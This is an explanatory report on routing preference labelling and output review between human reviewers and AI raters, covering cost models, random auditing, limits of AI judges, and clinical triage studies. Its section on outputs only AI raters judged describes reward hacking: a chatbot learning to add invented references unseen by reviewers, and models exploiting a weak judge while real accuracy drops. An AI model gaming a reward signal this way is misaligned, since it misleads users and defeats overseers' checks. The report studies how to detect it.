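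However, no one labelled new data for these experiments. When RLTHF called for a human label, it used one already in the dataset, and many of those labels no longer matched what people had chosen. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The edited labels served as the correct answers in all the experiments.

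They did this because human mistakes end up in the same part of the ranking as pairs that are hard for the AI, so RLTHF would keep selecting those mistakes. They also compared small models trained with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won against its pre-DPO version, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
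| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen "human" labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" labels, after editing | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Claude judged the models trained on the edited labels to be better. But an AI judge's preference for models trained on a reward model's edits is weak evidence that the people were wrong. The editing also makes the test easier, because it removes the human choices that are hardest for a reward model to predict.

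The experiments show that RLTHF is good at finding labels that differ from an answer key, but not that people would correct those labels, because the simulated person was always right (*h*(*x*) in the routing rule was 1 on every pair). Real reviewers do worse on cases where the AI is unsure, and RLTHF would repeat each of their mistakes four times. The claim that 6% or 7% of the human effort is enough is therefore an inference from a simulation.

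### HyPER: choosing a mixture by its result

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used new human labels and didn't need an answer key. Its router, HyPER, estimates how good a reward model would be if trained on a given mixture of human and AI labels, then picks the mixture with the best estimate.

They first collected MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with labels from both people and GPT-4. They trained reward models on different mixtures of these labels and scored them on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. In a separate account of the work, *Hybrid preferences*, Miranda (2024) explains that the predictor describes each mixture by how many pairs of each kind people label, such as 2,000 with long prompts and 500 with very similar answers. A quadratic regression relates these counts to the RewardBench score, so the estimated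 benefit of sending people more pairs of one kind can rise and then fall. HyPER can then compare many mixtures without training a reward model on each.

The chosen mixtures scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than human or AI labels alone. For MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat the fully human set. The approach also worked on datasets that weren't used to train the predictor.

These gains may overstate the practical benefit, because Miranda and colleagues used HyPER to choose mixtures that would do well on RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on seven newer tests sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. When Miranda and colleagues had the reward model pick the best of several answers on other benchmarks, the mixture's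 advantage was only 2–3%. They didn't train a chatbot on the mixed labels.

### Are the hardest pairs worth a person's time?

HyPER's regression also indicates that human labels helped most on pairs whose prompts were moderately complex, such as those with a moderate number of requirements, or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a person, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI.

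If people mislabel the most complex prompts, a company that sends them those prompts will waste some of their time. That possibility fits the finding that GPT-5-mini was least confident on questions that people also got wrong. But only the pattern in the benefits is measured, and MultiPref has no correct answers, so it can't show whether people's labels on the most complex prompts were wrong. A complex prompt can also be easy to label if one of the answers is obviously bad.

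Another possible explanation is that the model being trained can't use the hardest pairs even when their labels are right. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured difficulty by training a model on half of a dataset and checking how badly it predicted the labels in the other half. Including the difficult pairs in DPO training lowered win rates by 9.4% across four models. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, so mislabelling probably wasn't the main cause.

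Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. Frontier models are far larger, so they may be able to learn from almost all of the data. For a small model, though, a subtle pair could make the training data worse even if an expert labels it carefully and correctly.

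### What newer experiments use people for

No 2026 study seems to have repeated RLTHF or HyPER with current models and new human labels. Newer systems often send the difficult pairs to a stronger AI instead of to people, as in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025).

CoAct uses GPT-5 in place of a person, although it is presented as collaboration between people and AI. The model in training answers each question eight times and labels its most common answer as better than its least common one. If too few of the eight answers match the most common one, GPT-5 may check the label.

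After four rounds on a set of school mathematics problems, CoAct raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B from 23.5% to 43.6%, while training on randomly chosen pairs with GPT-5's labels raised it to 34.6%. Choosing better pairs accounts for little of that difference, since CoAct reached 36.4% when it used neither the AI's own labels nor extra AI-written questions. Adding only the AI's own labels raised accuracy to 41.2%.

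Xu, Parmar and colleagues conclude that selection matters less when the starting model is stronger, but their results fit this on only one of the three sets of problems. On the school problems, the gap between the best and worst selection methods was 9.0 points for Llama3-8B and 1.3 for the stronger Qwen3-4B, which started at 88.4% and had little room to improve. On the other two sets, the gap was wider for Qwen3-4B. They found that GPT-5 did about as well without reference answers as with them, and suggest that strong models can replace human labellers. All their tasks have objective answers, so the results provide little evidence about labelling preferences.

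Skywork-Reward-V2 gives people a different job, which is to label examples for AI models to follow. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million pairs. The first stage covered about a million, and people labelled some of these under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and AI assistants but made the final judgement themselves. A reward model then predicted those labels. Where it was wrong, the system looked for similar unlabelled pairs, and a group of AI models labelled them using the human-labelled pairs as examples. The second stage used no people.

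An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the resulting 26 million pairs beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. Removing the human labels from the process made the results worse. One human label can influence many AI labels, so people need to label examples of each kind of difficulty rather than every difficult pair. But if a person mislabels an example, the AI models may copy the mistake.

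### When people disagree about the hard pairs

All of this assumes that each pair has a correct label that a person can supply. But people may often disagree about the hard pairs, in which case a human label records one person's preference.

People often disagree when they label the same pair. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers labelled each pair, and *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. HyPER's design assumed that labellers within each group don't vary.

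Most of this disagreement doesn't come from carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in MultiPref by hand and found that answer length played a part in 38% of them and errors in the answers in 14%. One prompt was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and even an expert probably couldn't settle which is better.

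Individual preferences can be unstable too. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people failed to notice 91% of secret swaps of their recorded choices.

It is less clear how much the pairs people disagree about overlap with the pairs that are hard for the AI. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that agreement between an AI judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the most common human label was 0.80 when three or four of five people chose that label, and 0.755 when only two did. That is a small difference. Jha also found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed about equally often whether the models that wrote the answers were close in quality or far apart. Neither result shows which pairs a router would send to people, so it is only an inference that giving people the hard cases would give them mostly disputed ones.

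Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models prefer one answer about as strongly when people are split as when they agree, so their scores don't show which pairs people disagree on. Reward models that predict a range of opinions were better at telling these cases apart, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. But training them takes several human labels per pair, which uses some of the labour that routing was supposed to save.

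The company also has to decide whose preferences to collect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, notes that the value of a question depends partly on who answers it. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, built this into a router and followed the mixed labels through to trained models. Qwen3-4B predicted how each of many fictional users would choose between two answers. Three other models made the same predictions, and their average served as an estimate of the truth. If Qwen gives answer A a probability *p* of being preferred and the other models' average is μ, the estimated error is

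μ(1 − *p*)² + (1 − μ)*p*².

When Qwen is unsure (*p* = 0.5), this value is always 0.25. When Qwen gives 0.9 and the other models give 0.2, it is 0.65. The router therefore prioritizes a confident label that the other models contradict over an unsure one. It also gives extra weight to users whose preferences the AI labels represent badly, and to a group that the developer selects.

With true labels for 20% of the pairs, the trained models achieved 75–86% of the improvement from using true labels for every pair. Choosing the pairs by Qwen's own uncertainty achieved only 40–49% of it. The absolute differences were small, with the router beating the best competing method by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Thirteen people also ranked answers from four of the trained models. The models trained on the routed mixture and on all the true labels had almost the same average rank (2.30 and 2.31), compared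 with 2.75 for the model trained on a random mixture, but the model trained on all the true labels came first more often.

This is the most direct evidence that a mixture of labels can produce nearly as good a model as a full set. But the fictional users' preferences were synthetic, so their labels were correct by definition, as in RLTHF.

### Outputs that only AI raters have judged

Routing by confidence could also let an AI rater's error grow during training. Suppose the rater confidently prefers answers with many references, even invented ones, so human reviewers never see those pairs. The reward model learns to score references highly, and the chatbot learns to add more. In the next round, more of the chatbot's answers contain invented references, and reviewers don't see those either because the rater is still confident.

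When Oh and colleagues trained small models against DeBERTa, a weak AI judge, the models often won more than 90% of the judge's comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. People had no role in the experiment, so it shows what can happen when a model trains against a weak judge, but not whether routing cases between people and AI makes this outcome more likely.

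AI raters also make systematic mistakes. Jha tested three open models from 2026, and all of them agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If a company's reviewers are experts, the AI labels on the remaining pairs may train the chatbot towards what crowdworkers like. CoAct's formula doesn't cover this because it assumes that mistakes are random. Adding more labels reduces the effect of random mistakes but reinforces a shared bias.

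The usual check on a reward model, how accurately it picks the better answer in a pair, might not reveal the damage from corrupt labels. Wu corrupted increasing shares of the labels used to train small reward models. By the time a sixth to a third of the labels were corrupt, the reward signal had fallen by half, but the models' accuracy had barely changed.

No experiment seems to have tracked whether a chatbot trained on routed labels moves towards outputs that people never judged, so that part of the objection is an inference. There is some evidence for a remedy. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting human comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. A company loses this protection if it collects all its human labels before training.

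CoAct reserves some of its checks for labels on which the model's answers mostly agree. It picks the questions least similar to those the model is known to have answered correctly, judging similarity by the model's internal state. In the fourth round with Llama3-8B, 83–87% of the labels picked this way were wrong, a much higher share than among labels picked at random. Llama3-8B is a weak model, so the same method would probably find fewer mistakes in a current AI rater's confident labels.

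## How much human work can be saved, and what must still be checked?

The cost of overseeing a stream of cases has three parts, which are the AI judgements, the human reviews and the mistakes that remain. For *N* cases, let *e* be the share that goes to people and *E* the number of wrong judgements left at the end. If the AI rater judges every case first, the total is

*N* × *c*ₘ + *N* × *e* × *c*ₕ + *L* × *E*.

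Suppose the company now has a million answers to check each month. An AI judgement costs 2 cents, a human review $3 and a mistake $20. The table gives invented accuracies for four bands of the AI rater's confidence.

| AI rater's confidence | Answers | AI rater right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 50,000 | 55% | 80% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100,000 | 70% | 82% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 150,000 | 87% | 86% |
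| Above 0.9 | 700,000 | 98% | 90% |

The company can send people every answer below some cut-off. Each total below includes $20,000 for AI judgements.

| Cut-off | Human reviews | Mistakes left | Human cost | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 86,000 | $0 | $1,720,000 | $1,740,000 |
| 0.6 | 50,000 | 73,500 | $150,000 | $1,470,000 | $1,640,000 |
| 0.8 | 150,000 | 61,500 | $450,000 | $1,230,000 | $1,700,000 |
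| 0.9 | 300,000 | 63,000 | $900,000 | $1,260,000 | $2,180,000 |
| Review everything | 1,000,000 | 119,000 | $3,000,000 | $2,380,000 | $5,400,000 |

The cheapest cut-off is 0.6, which gives people 5% of the answers. A cut-off of 0.8 leaves the fewest mistakes, but the extra reviews cost $300,000 and prevent only $240,000 of damage. They would be worthwhile if a mistake cost more than $25. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 makes the result worse however much a mistake costs, because people are slightly less accurate than the AI rater in the third band.

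If the number of answers doubles and the company can still review only 50,000, it can check just half of the lowest band. Mistakes rise from 73,500 to 159,500, and the total cost rises from $1.64 million to $3.38 million. This total cost is only $100,000 more than if the company had also doubled its reviewers, because the AI rater already handled 95% of the answers. But an extra $3 review would now go to the lowest band and prevent $5 of damage, up from $2.40 before the increase, when it would have gone to the second band.

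The company could instead ask the same reviewers to check all 100,000 low-confidence answers in the same number of hours. If hurrying lowers their accuracy from 80% to 67.5%, they will remove 12,500 mistakes overall, as many as they would by checking half the answers carefully. If it lowers their accuracy further, the company would do better to have them check only half.

### The price of a correction

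Net corrections are the mistakes that people fix minus the ones they introduce. Each one costs, on average,

*c*ₕ / (*h* − *m*),

the price of a review divided by the person's advantage in accuracy. In the invented stream, that is $12 in the lowest band and $25 in the next.

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, each net correction from routing sentences to people took roughly two hours of raters' time. This is an estimate based on figures that Jain and colleagues published, and they don't calculate it themselves. People rated the 280 routed sentences about 5.5 times each, or 1,540 ratings in all, which takes 61 hours at the study's average speed of 25.2 ratings an hour. Routing raised accuracy on the full set by 1.6 percentage points, or about 31 sentences. The two-hour estimate may be too low, because the speed is an average over all 1,918 sentences and uncertain ones may take longer.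 In a later round that used only less certain sentences, people averaged 14.2 ratings an hour, although most of them also had AI assistance to read. At that speed, a correction would take about three and a half hours.

Most of this time went on extra ratings of the same sentences. Single raters in the later round were right on 67.3% of the routed sentences, and the AI rater on 60.5%. One rating per sentence would give about 19 net corrections in 11 hours at the faster speed, or 35 minutes each. The other 50 hours added about 12 corrections, at more than four hours each. A company with few reviewers might do better to get one rating on more cases, provided people are still more accurate than the AI on them.

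Showing people search results and quotations slowed them to 14.8 ratings an hour but seems to have reduced the time people spent per correction. With the same 5.5 ratings per sentence, each correction works out to about an hour and a half of human work, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

Routing still saved most of the human work. Having people rate every sentence would have taken about 420 hours, nearly seven times as long, and would have been less accurate than using the AI rater alone.

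### Reviewing enough to meet a target

A company may not know what a mistake costs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, avoid this problem by fixing the accuracy that people and AI must reach together, then looking for the cheapest cut-off that achieves it. If the AI is right on a share *a* of the cases it keeps and people are right on a share *a*ₕ of the cases they review, the combined accuracy is

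(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *a*ₕ,

and the cost per case is *c*ₘ + *e* × *c*ₕ.

Researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One type of question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used half the cases to choose each system's cut-off and the other half to test it. A system qualified only if the test showed with 95% confidence that it met the target.

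On the first half, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet needed them to review 29.6%, about a quarter fewer. Sonnet's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4. A company choosing between the models by accuracy alone would probably have missed the difference in human work.

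GLM-5.2 didn't qualify. With people reviewing 10.9% of its cases, it reached an estimated 76.2%, which was so close to the target that the true figure could easily have been below it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the only cut-off that met the target in the first half sent every case to people.

No clinician reviewed any cases for this study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that people would be right on 90% of the cases they received. They calculated that people would need to be right on 67.7% of those cases for Sonnet to qualify and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. If people were right 71.3% of the time, as they were on the routed sentences in the fact-checking study, only three of the 16 systems would qualify. Clinicians may well do better on patient records than the online participants did on facts, but a hospital would need to measure this before relying on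 the savings.

Human accuracy also limits how high the target can be. When people were assumed to be 90% accurate, even a target of 85% required them to review more than 90% of cases for every system. Routing saves little work when the target is close to human accuracy and the AI's confident answers are less accurate than the target.

### When reviewers choose how carefully to check

These calculations assume that a review always buys the same accuracy. In practice, reviewers decide how much effort to make. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who weighs that effort against a personal reward for getting the task right. The worker can do the task by hand, give it to an AI and check the output, or give it to the AI and check nothing. Let the AI be right with probability *p*ₐ and the worker with probability *p*ᵥᵥ. If a check catches a share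 φ of the AI's mistakes and the worker then redoes those tasks, the chance of a correct result is

*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × φ × *p*ᵥᵥ.

In the main example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker must catch at least 38% of the AI's mistakes for delegation to be as accurate as working by hand.

Huang and colleagues prove that a slight improvement in AI can abruptly change a worker's best choice from working by hand to delegating without checking. The employer usually loses more from a mistake than the worker does, so a better AI can leave the employer worse off. A shortage of time can have a similar effect by ruling out manual work or careful checks. Workers check in more situations if the employer pays them for checks it can observe.

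The model is theoretical, and its one worked example with real data is very small. A clinician examined 38 patient cases, and a case counted as correct only if the answers matched the experts' on all 14 possible conditions. The clinician got 17 cases right alone, and the AI alone got 14. With AI help, the clinician got 15 right and spent about a third less time per case. In the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's mistakes. The two-case drop could easily be chance, but a hospital that tracked only hours would see the time saved and miss any loss of accuracy.

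### What reviews of uncertain cases can't reveal

In the fact-checking study, people reviewed about 111 of the sentences that the AI rater had judged incorrectly. Another 125 or so mistakes were among the 1,638 AI verdicts that the router kept without human review. Jain and colleagues could count these mistakes because they had a correct label for every sentence, which a company in normal operation does not have.

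Suppose two AI raters perform identically on answers where their confidence is below 0.6, but on the rest, one is wrong 1% of the time and the other 10%. If people review only the answers below 0.6, the records will be the same for both raters, and no calculation from those records can show which rater makes more errors.

The remedy is to give every case a known, nonzero chance of review. Cases with a low chance are underrepresented among the reviews, so each one has to count for more. If a case's chance of review is *π*, a mistake found in it counts as 1/*π* mistakes. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

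In the stream of a million answers, the company could review all 50,000 in the lowest band and a random 1% of the other 950,000. For now, suppose that a review always reveals whether the AI rater was wrong. Reviewers would find 22,500 mistakes in the lowest band, each counting once. Among the 9,500 random reviews they would find about 635, each counting 100 times. The estimated total is

22,500 + 635 × 100 = 86,000,

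or 8.6% of all answers, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Simply dividing the mistakes found by the number of reviews would give 39%, because the reviewers saw so many uncertain cases. The random reviews cost $28,500, which adds less than 2% to the company's total.

The chance of review shouldn't be too small for any answer. If an answer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of review is picked and found to be wrong, it counts as 10,000 mistakes in the estimate, so a single draw can make the estimate far too high.

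*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the chances of human review that give the most precise estimate of an average rating within a budget. For yes-or-no verdicts, a case's chance of review should be proportional to the square root of the AI rater's chance of being wrong, up to a point beyond which people review every case. If the AI rater is wrong on 36% of medical answers and 4% of recipes, a medical answer should be three times as likely to be reviewed as a recipe. The company has to guess these error rates beforehand, but a bad guess only makes the estimate less precise, as long as the company weights each case according to the chance of review it actually used.

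Companies often watch the results as they arrive and stop once they look clear. This makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because each look is another opportunity to be misled by chance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for computing intervals that stay valid however often someone looks. The guarantee requires choosing items for human review at random, with known probabilities, but it doesn't require the AI rater to be accurate or calibrated. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. A simple random sample whose size was fixed beforehand would need at most 385, so being able to stop early more than doubles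 the number of labels needed.

### How many random audits are enough?

In a random audit, people review cases drawn by chance, whatever the AI rater's confidence. If a share *p* of the verdicts are wrong, the chance that *n* audits find no mistakes is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the error rate is 0.1%, the chance of finding no mistakes in 2,995 audits is just under 5%. So if about 3,000 audits find no mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. A limit of 1% takes 299 audits with no mistakes, and a limit of 0.01% takes nearly 30,000.

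The company needs about 3,000 audits whether the AI rates a hundred thousand answers or a hundred million, so random audits, unlike routed reviews, can become a smaller share of the work as volume grows. But the result applies only to the average error rate across all the answers that could have been sampled. If the company wants the same assurance for Portuguese alone, it needs about 3,000 audits in Portuguese. It also needs a new set of audits after replacing the AI rater, unless it has another reason to think the error rate hasn't changed.

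An AI rater with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still fail the test 78% of the time by making at least one mistake in 3,000 audits. The company could plan in advance to allow one mistake, but then it would need about 4,700 audits. Even an error rate just under the 0.1% limit would mean nearly a thousand mistakes in a million answers.

The auditors also have to be much more accurate than ordinary reviewers. If they miss half of the AI rater's mistakes, 3,000 audits that find no errors only support an upper limit of 0.2% on its error rate. If they wrongly object to 1% of correct verdicts, they will raise about 30 false alarms that someone has to re-examine. At the fact-checking study's speed, 5.5 ratings for each of 3,000 cases would take about 650 hours. Even then, majority votes by those participants, who were right only about 80% of the time, couldn't confirm an error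 rate anywhere near 0.1%.

### Can AI judgements replace some of the audits?

A company that wants to estimate an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct, can have an AI rater score a large set of answers and people score a small random part of it. The human scores show how far the AI rater's average is too high or too low, and the company corrects for this, which is called debiasing. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the human scores alone, but only under some conditions.

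Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels this saves. Let *n*\* be the number the company would need without AI scores, and ρ the correlation between AI and human scores. However many AI scores it adds, the company still needs at least

*n*\* × (1 − ρ²)

human labels. If *n*\* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, the minimum is 60. With 2,000 AI scores the company already needs only 65, so adding millions more would save at most five labels.

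Auditing some kinds of answer more heavily than others doesn't help much either. In one of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for half the answers and 0.3 for the rest. The best division of audits between the two halves requires 94 human labels, while auditing both at the same rate requires about 101 by Kim's formula.

The saving therefore depends on how high ρ² can be. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the AI judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. In that case, debiasing can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

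To see why, suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge misses 40 of the wrong answers, it catches 60. Its other 60 mistakes are correct answers that it rejects, so half of its 120 rejections are wrong. That share is the same however the 100 mistakes are divided, and it is higher if the judge makes more mistakes. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and rejects 100 correct ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the company needs 56% as many human labels as it would without the judge.

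The judge in this example agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but so would a judge that approved every answer, and that judge would save no labels. When most answers are correct, as they increasingly are for strong models, agreement is a poor guide to how many labels a judge can save.

The theorem applies when answers are scored right or wrong, human labels are drawn uniformly at random, the judge is right at least half the time, and the company uses an unbiased estimate. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for a standard debiasing method when the judge gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Their experimental results fit the theory, though the models they used are now old. On the knowledge test MMLU, yes-or-no judges more than doubled the value of human labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, GPT-4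 never doubled it.

Companies can save more than half the labels when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum saving rises to three-quarters. Choosing cases unevenly might also help, although Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely saved more than half the labels for the strongest models. Crowdworkers' labels can also replace at most half of the expert ones if their majority vote is less accurate than the model they are evaluating.

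## What has happened where work is already divided by difficulty?

Some hospitals, companies and software tools already give some cases more human attention than others. The best evidence comes from breast screening, because researchers can find out later which patients had cancer.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Britain and much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). This finds cancer in only about 5 women in 1,000, so most second readings probably change nothing. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans should get a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

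The AI gave each scan in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The average therefore fell from about 2 readings per scan to about 1.1, so roughly one scan in ten must have had a second reader.

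Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly clears.

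| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't show that it was better.

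The evidence that radiologists found more cancers is stronger, but it is less clear what the increase means for patients. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. Chance could account for part of that gap, but if it doesn't, most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. The position paper points out that most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early helped, though some might never have harmed the patient.

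Extra detection did not come with many more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both.

MASAI's results favour routing, but the trial tested a cautious form of it. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas, and the trial can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of routing. It also can't show what would have happened if nobody had read the scans with the lowest scores.

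The score also measured how likely a scan was to show cancer, so a scan that was hard to read could still score 3. *Performance across different versions* compared how cancers scored with the software version that MASAI used and with a newer one. With the newer version, the share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers that did so barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update therefore improved the scores of cancers that radiologists were already finding, and under MASAI's rule more than half of the interval cancers would still have had only one reader. Some of those cancers may not have been visible on the scan. Still, a company that tests a new router only on mistakes its reviewers have caught could see a similar improvement and learn little about the mistakes they miss.

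### Learning when to call a clinician

People chose MASAI's cut-off, but CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, learns from past cases when to defer. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it for hospitals that buy a diagnostic AI and cannot alter it. They describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023.

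CoDoC needs three facts about each past case, which are the AI's score between 0 (certainly healthy) and 1 (certainly diseased), the clinician's opinion, and the truth, for example from a biopsy. It never sees the image. Suppose the AI would call a scan healthy. Passing it to a clinician helps if the patient has cancer and the clinician notices, and does harm if the patient is healthy and the clinician raises a false alarm. At a score *s*, the system should therefore defer when

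λ × P(*s*, clinician says cancer | cancer) > (1 − λ) × P(*s*, clinician says cancer | healthy).

Each P is the frequency of that combination of score and opinion among patients with cancer or among healthy ones. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. The reverse comparison applies to scans that the AI would call cancerous. This is the routing rule's comparison of *h*(*x*) with *m*(*x*), with a separate weight for each kind of mistake.

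*Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains CoDoC with an example in which the AI keeps the cases with very low and very high scores, and clinicians get those in the middle. In MASAI, by contrast, two radiologists read the scans with the highest AI scores for suspicion of cancer. Both choices can be sensible, because CoDoC sends people the scans on which they are likely to be more accurate than the AI, while MASAI gave more attention to women who were more likely to have cancer.

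Cancer is rare, so the cut-offs for the middle band are hard to set. One American dataset had only 26 cancers for tuning, so many pairs of cut-offs fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimated frequencies before comparing them. On that dataset, smoothing gave better results on new cases than searching directly for the best cut-offs. On large datasets, the two methods did about equally well.

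The main test used old scans from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The simulated system let the AI decide about two-thirds of the cases and gave the rest to the usual two readers, with a third opinion where needed. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Callbacks fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and the system found as many cancers as double reading did. Dvijotham and colleagues put the fall in false positives at 25%, although their reported specificities of 96.1% and 96.9% imply a fall of about 20%.

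With λ set to favour finding cancers, sensitivity rose from 67.6% to 71.0%, while specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. The paper describes the specificity as "non-inferior", but it used a margin of five percentage points, and the fall means that false alarms among healthy women rose by about a quarter. A hospital might gladly accept more false alarms in exchange for finding more cancers.

The tuberculosis results are more useful for deciding when to stop routing cases. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Radiologists and five commercial AI products had judged which patients needed a laboratory test. All five products did better than the radiologists, but CoDoC still improved three of them by passing a quarter to a third of cases to a radiologist, and reduced false positives by 5–15%.

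The router couldn't improve the two strongest products. To test whether a better one could, Dvijotham and colleagues let the system use up to ten separate bands of scores and fitted them directly to the test answers. Even with this advantage, it did hardly better than the AI alone, so any router that used only the AI's score would have failed too. A router that also used other information, such as the patient's age or the image quality, might have done better, but the test doesn't cover that. A company could run the same check on its own records before hiring reviewers, because cut-offs chosen in advance will gain no more than cut-offs fitted to the answers.

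No clinician worked with CoDoC in these tests. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical" because it used past opinions from clinicians who had read an ordinary mixture of scans. A radiologist who receives only doubtful scans may read them differently. A hospital would also have to keep sending clinicians a small random sample of the cases the AI now decides, to detect whether the band moves.

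### Cases that are hard for doctors and not for the AI

Both systems used an AI score to determine where people were needed. A simpler policy is to give people the cases that the profession considers difficult. Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, suggests that this policy can work badly.

*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) describes how Microsoft's diagnostic system works through a case in steps. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient, which examinations and tests to order, and how to revise the working diagnosis after each result. General physicians also worked on the cases. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports results for two sets of cases. The complex set has 304 cases, all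 taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the other consists of emergency cases closer to everyday practice.

| | Complex cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians | 36% | 47% |
| Difference | 47 points | 33 points |

The physicians could use textbooks and online references on the complex cases. Without them, they scored 22%.

Suppose a clinic had 100 cases of each kind, and the physicians and the AI performed as they did in the study. If physicians took the complex cases and the AI took the rest, the clinic would get 116 of 200 right. It would get 130 right if they swapped and 163 if the AI took every case.

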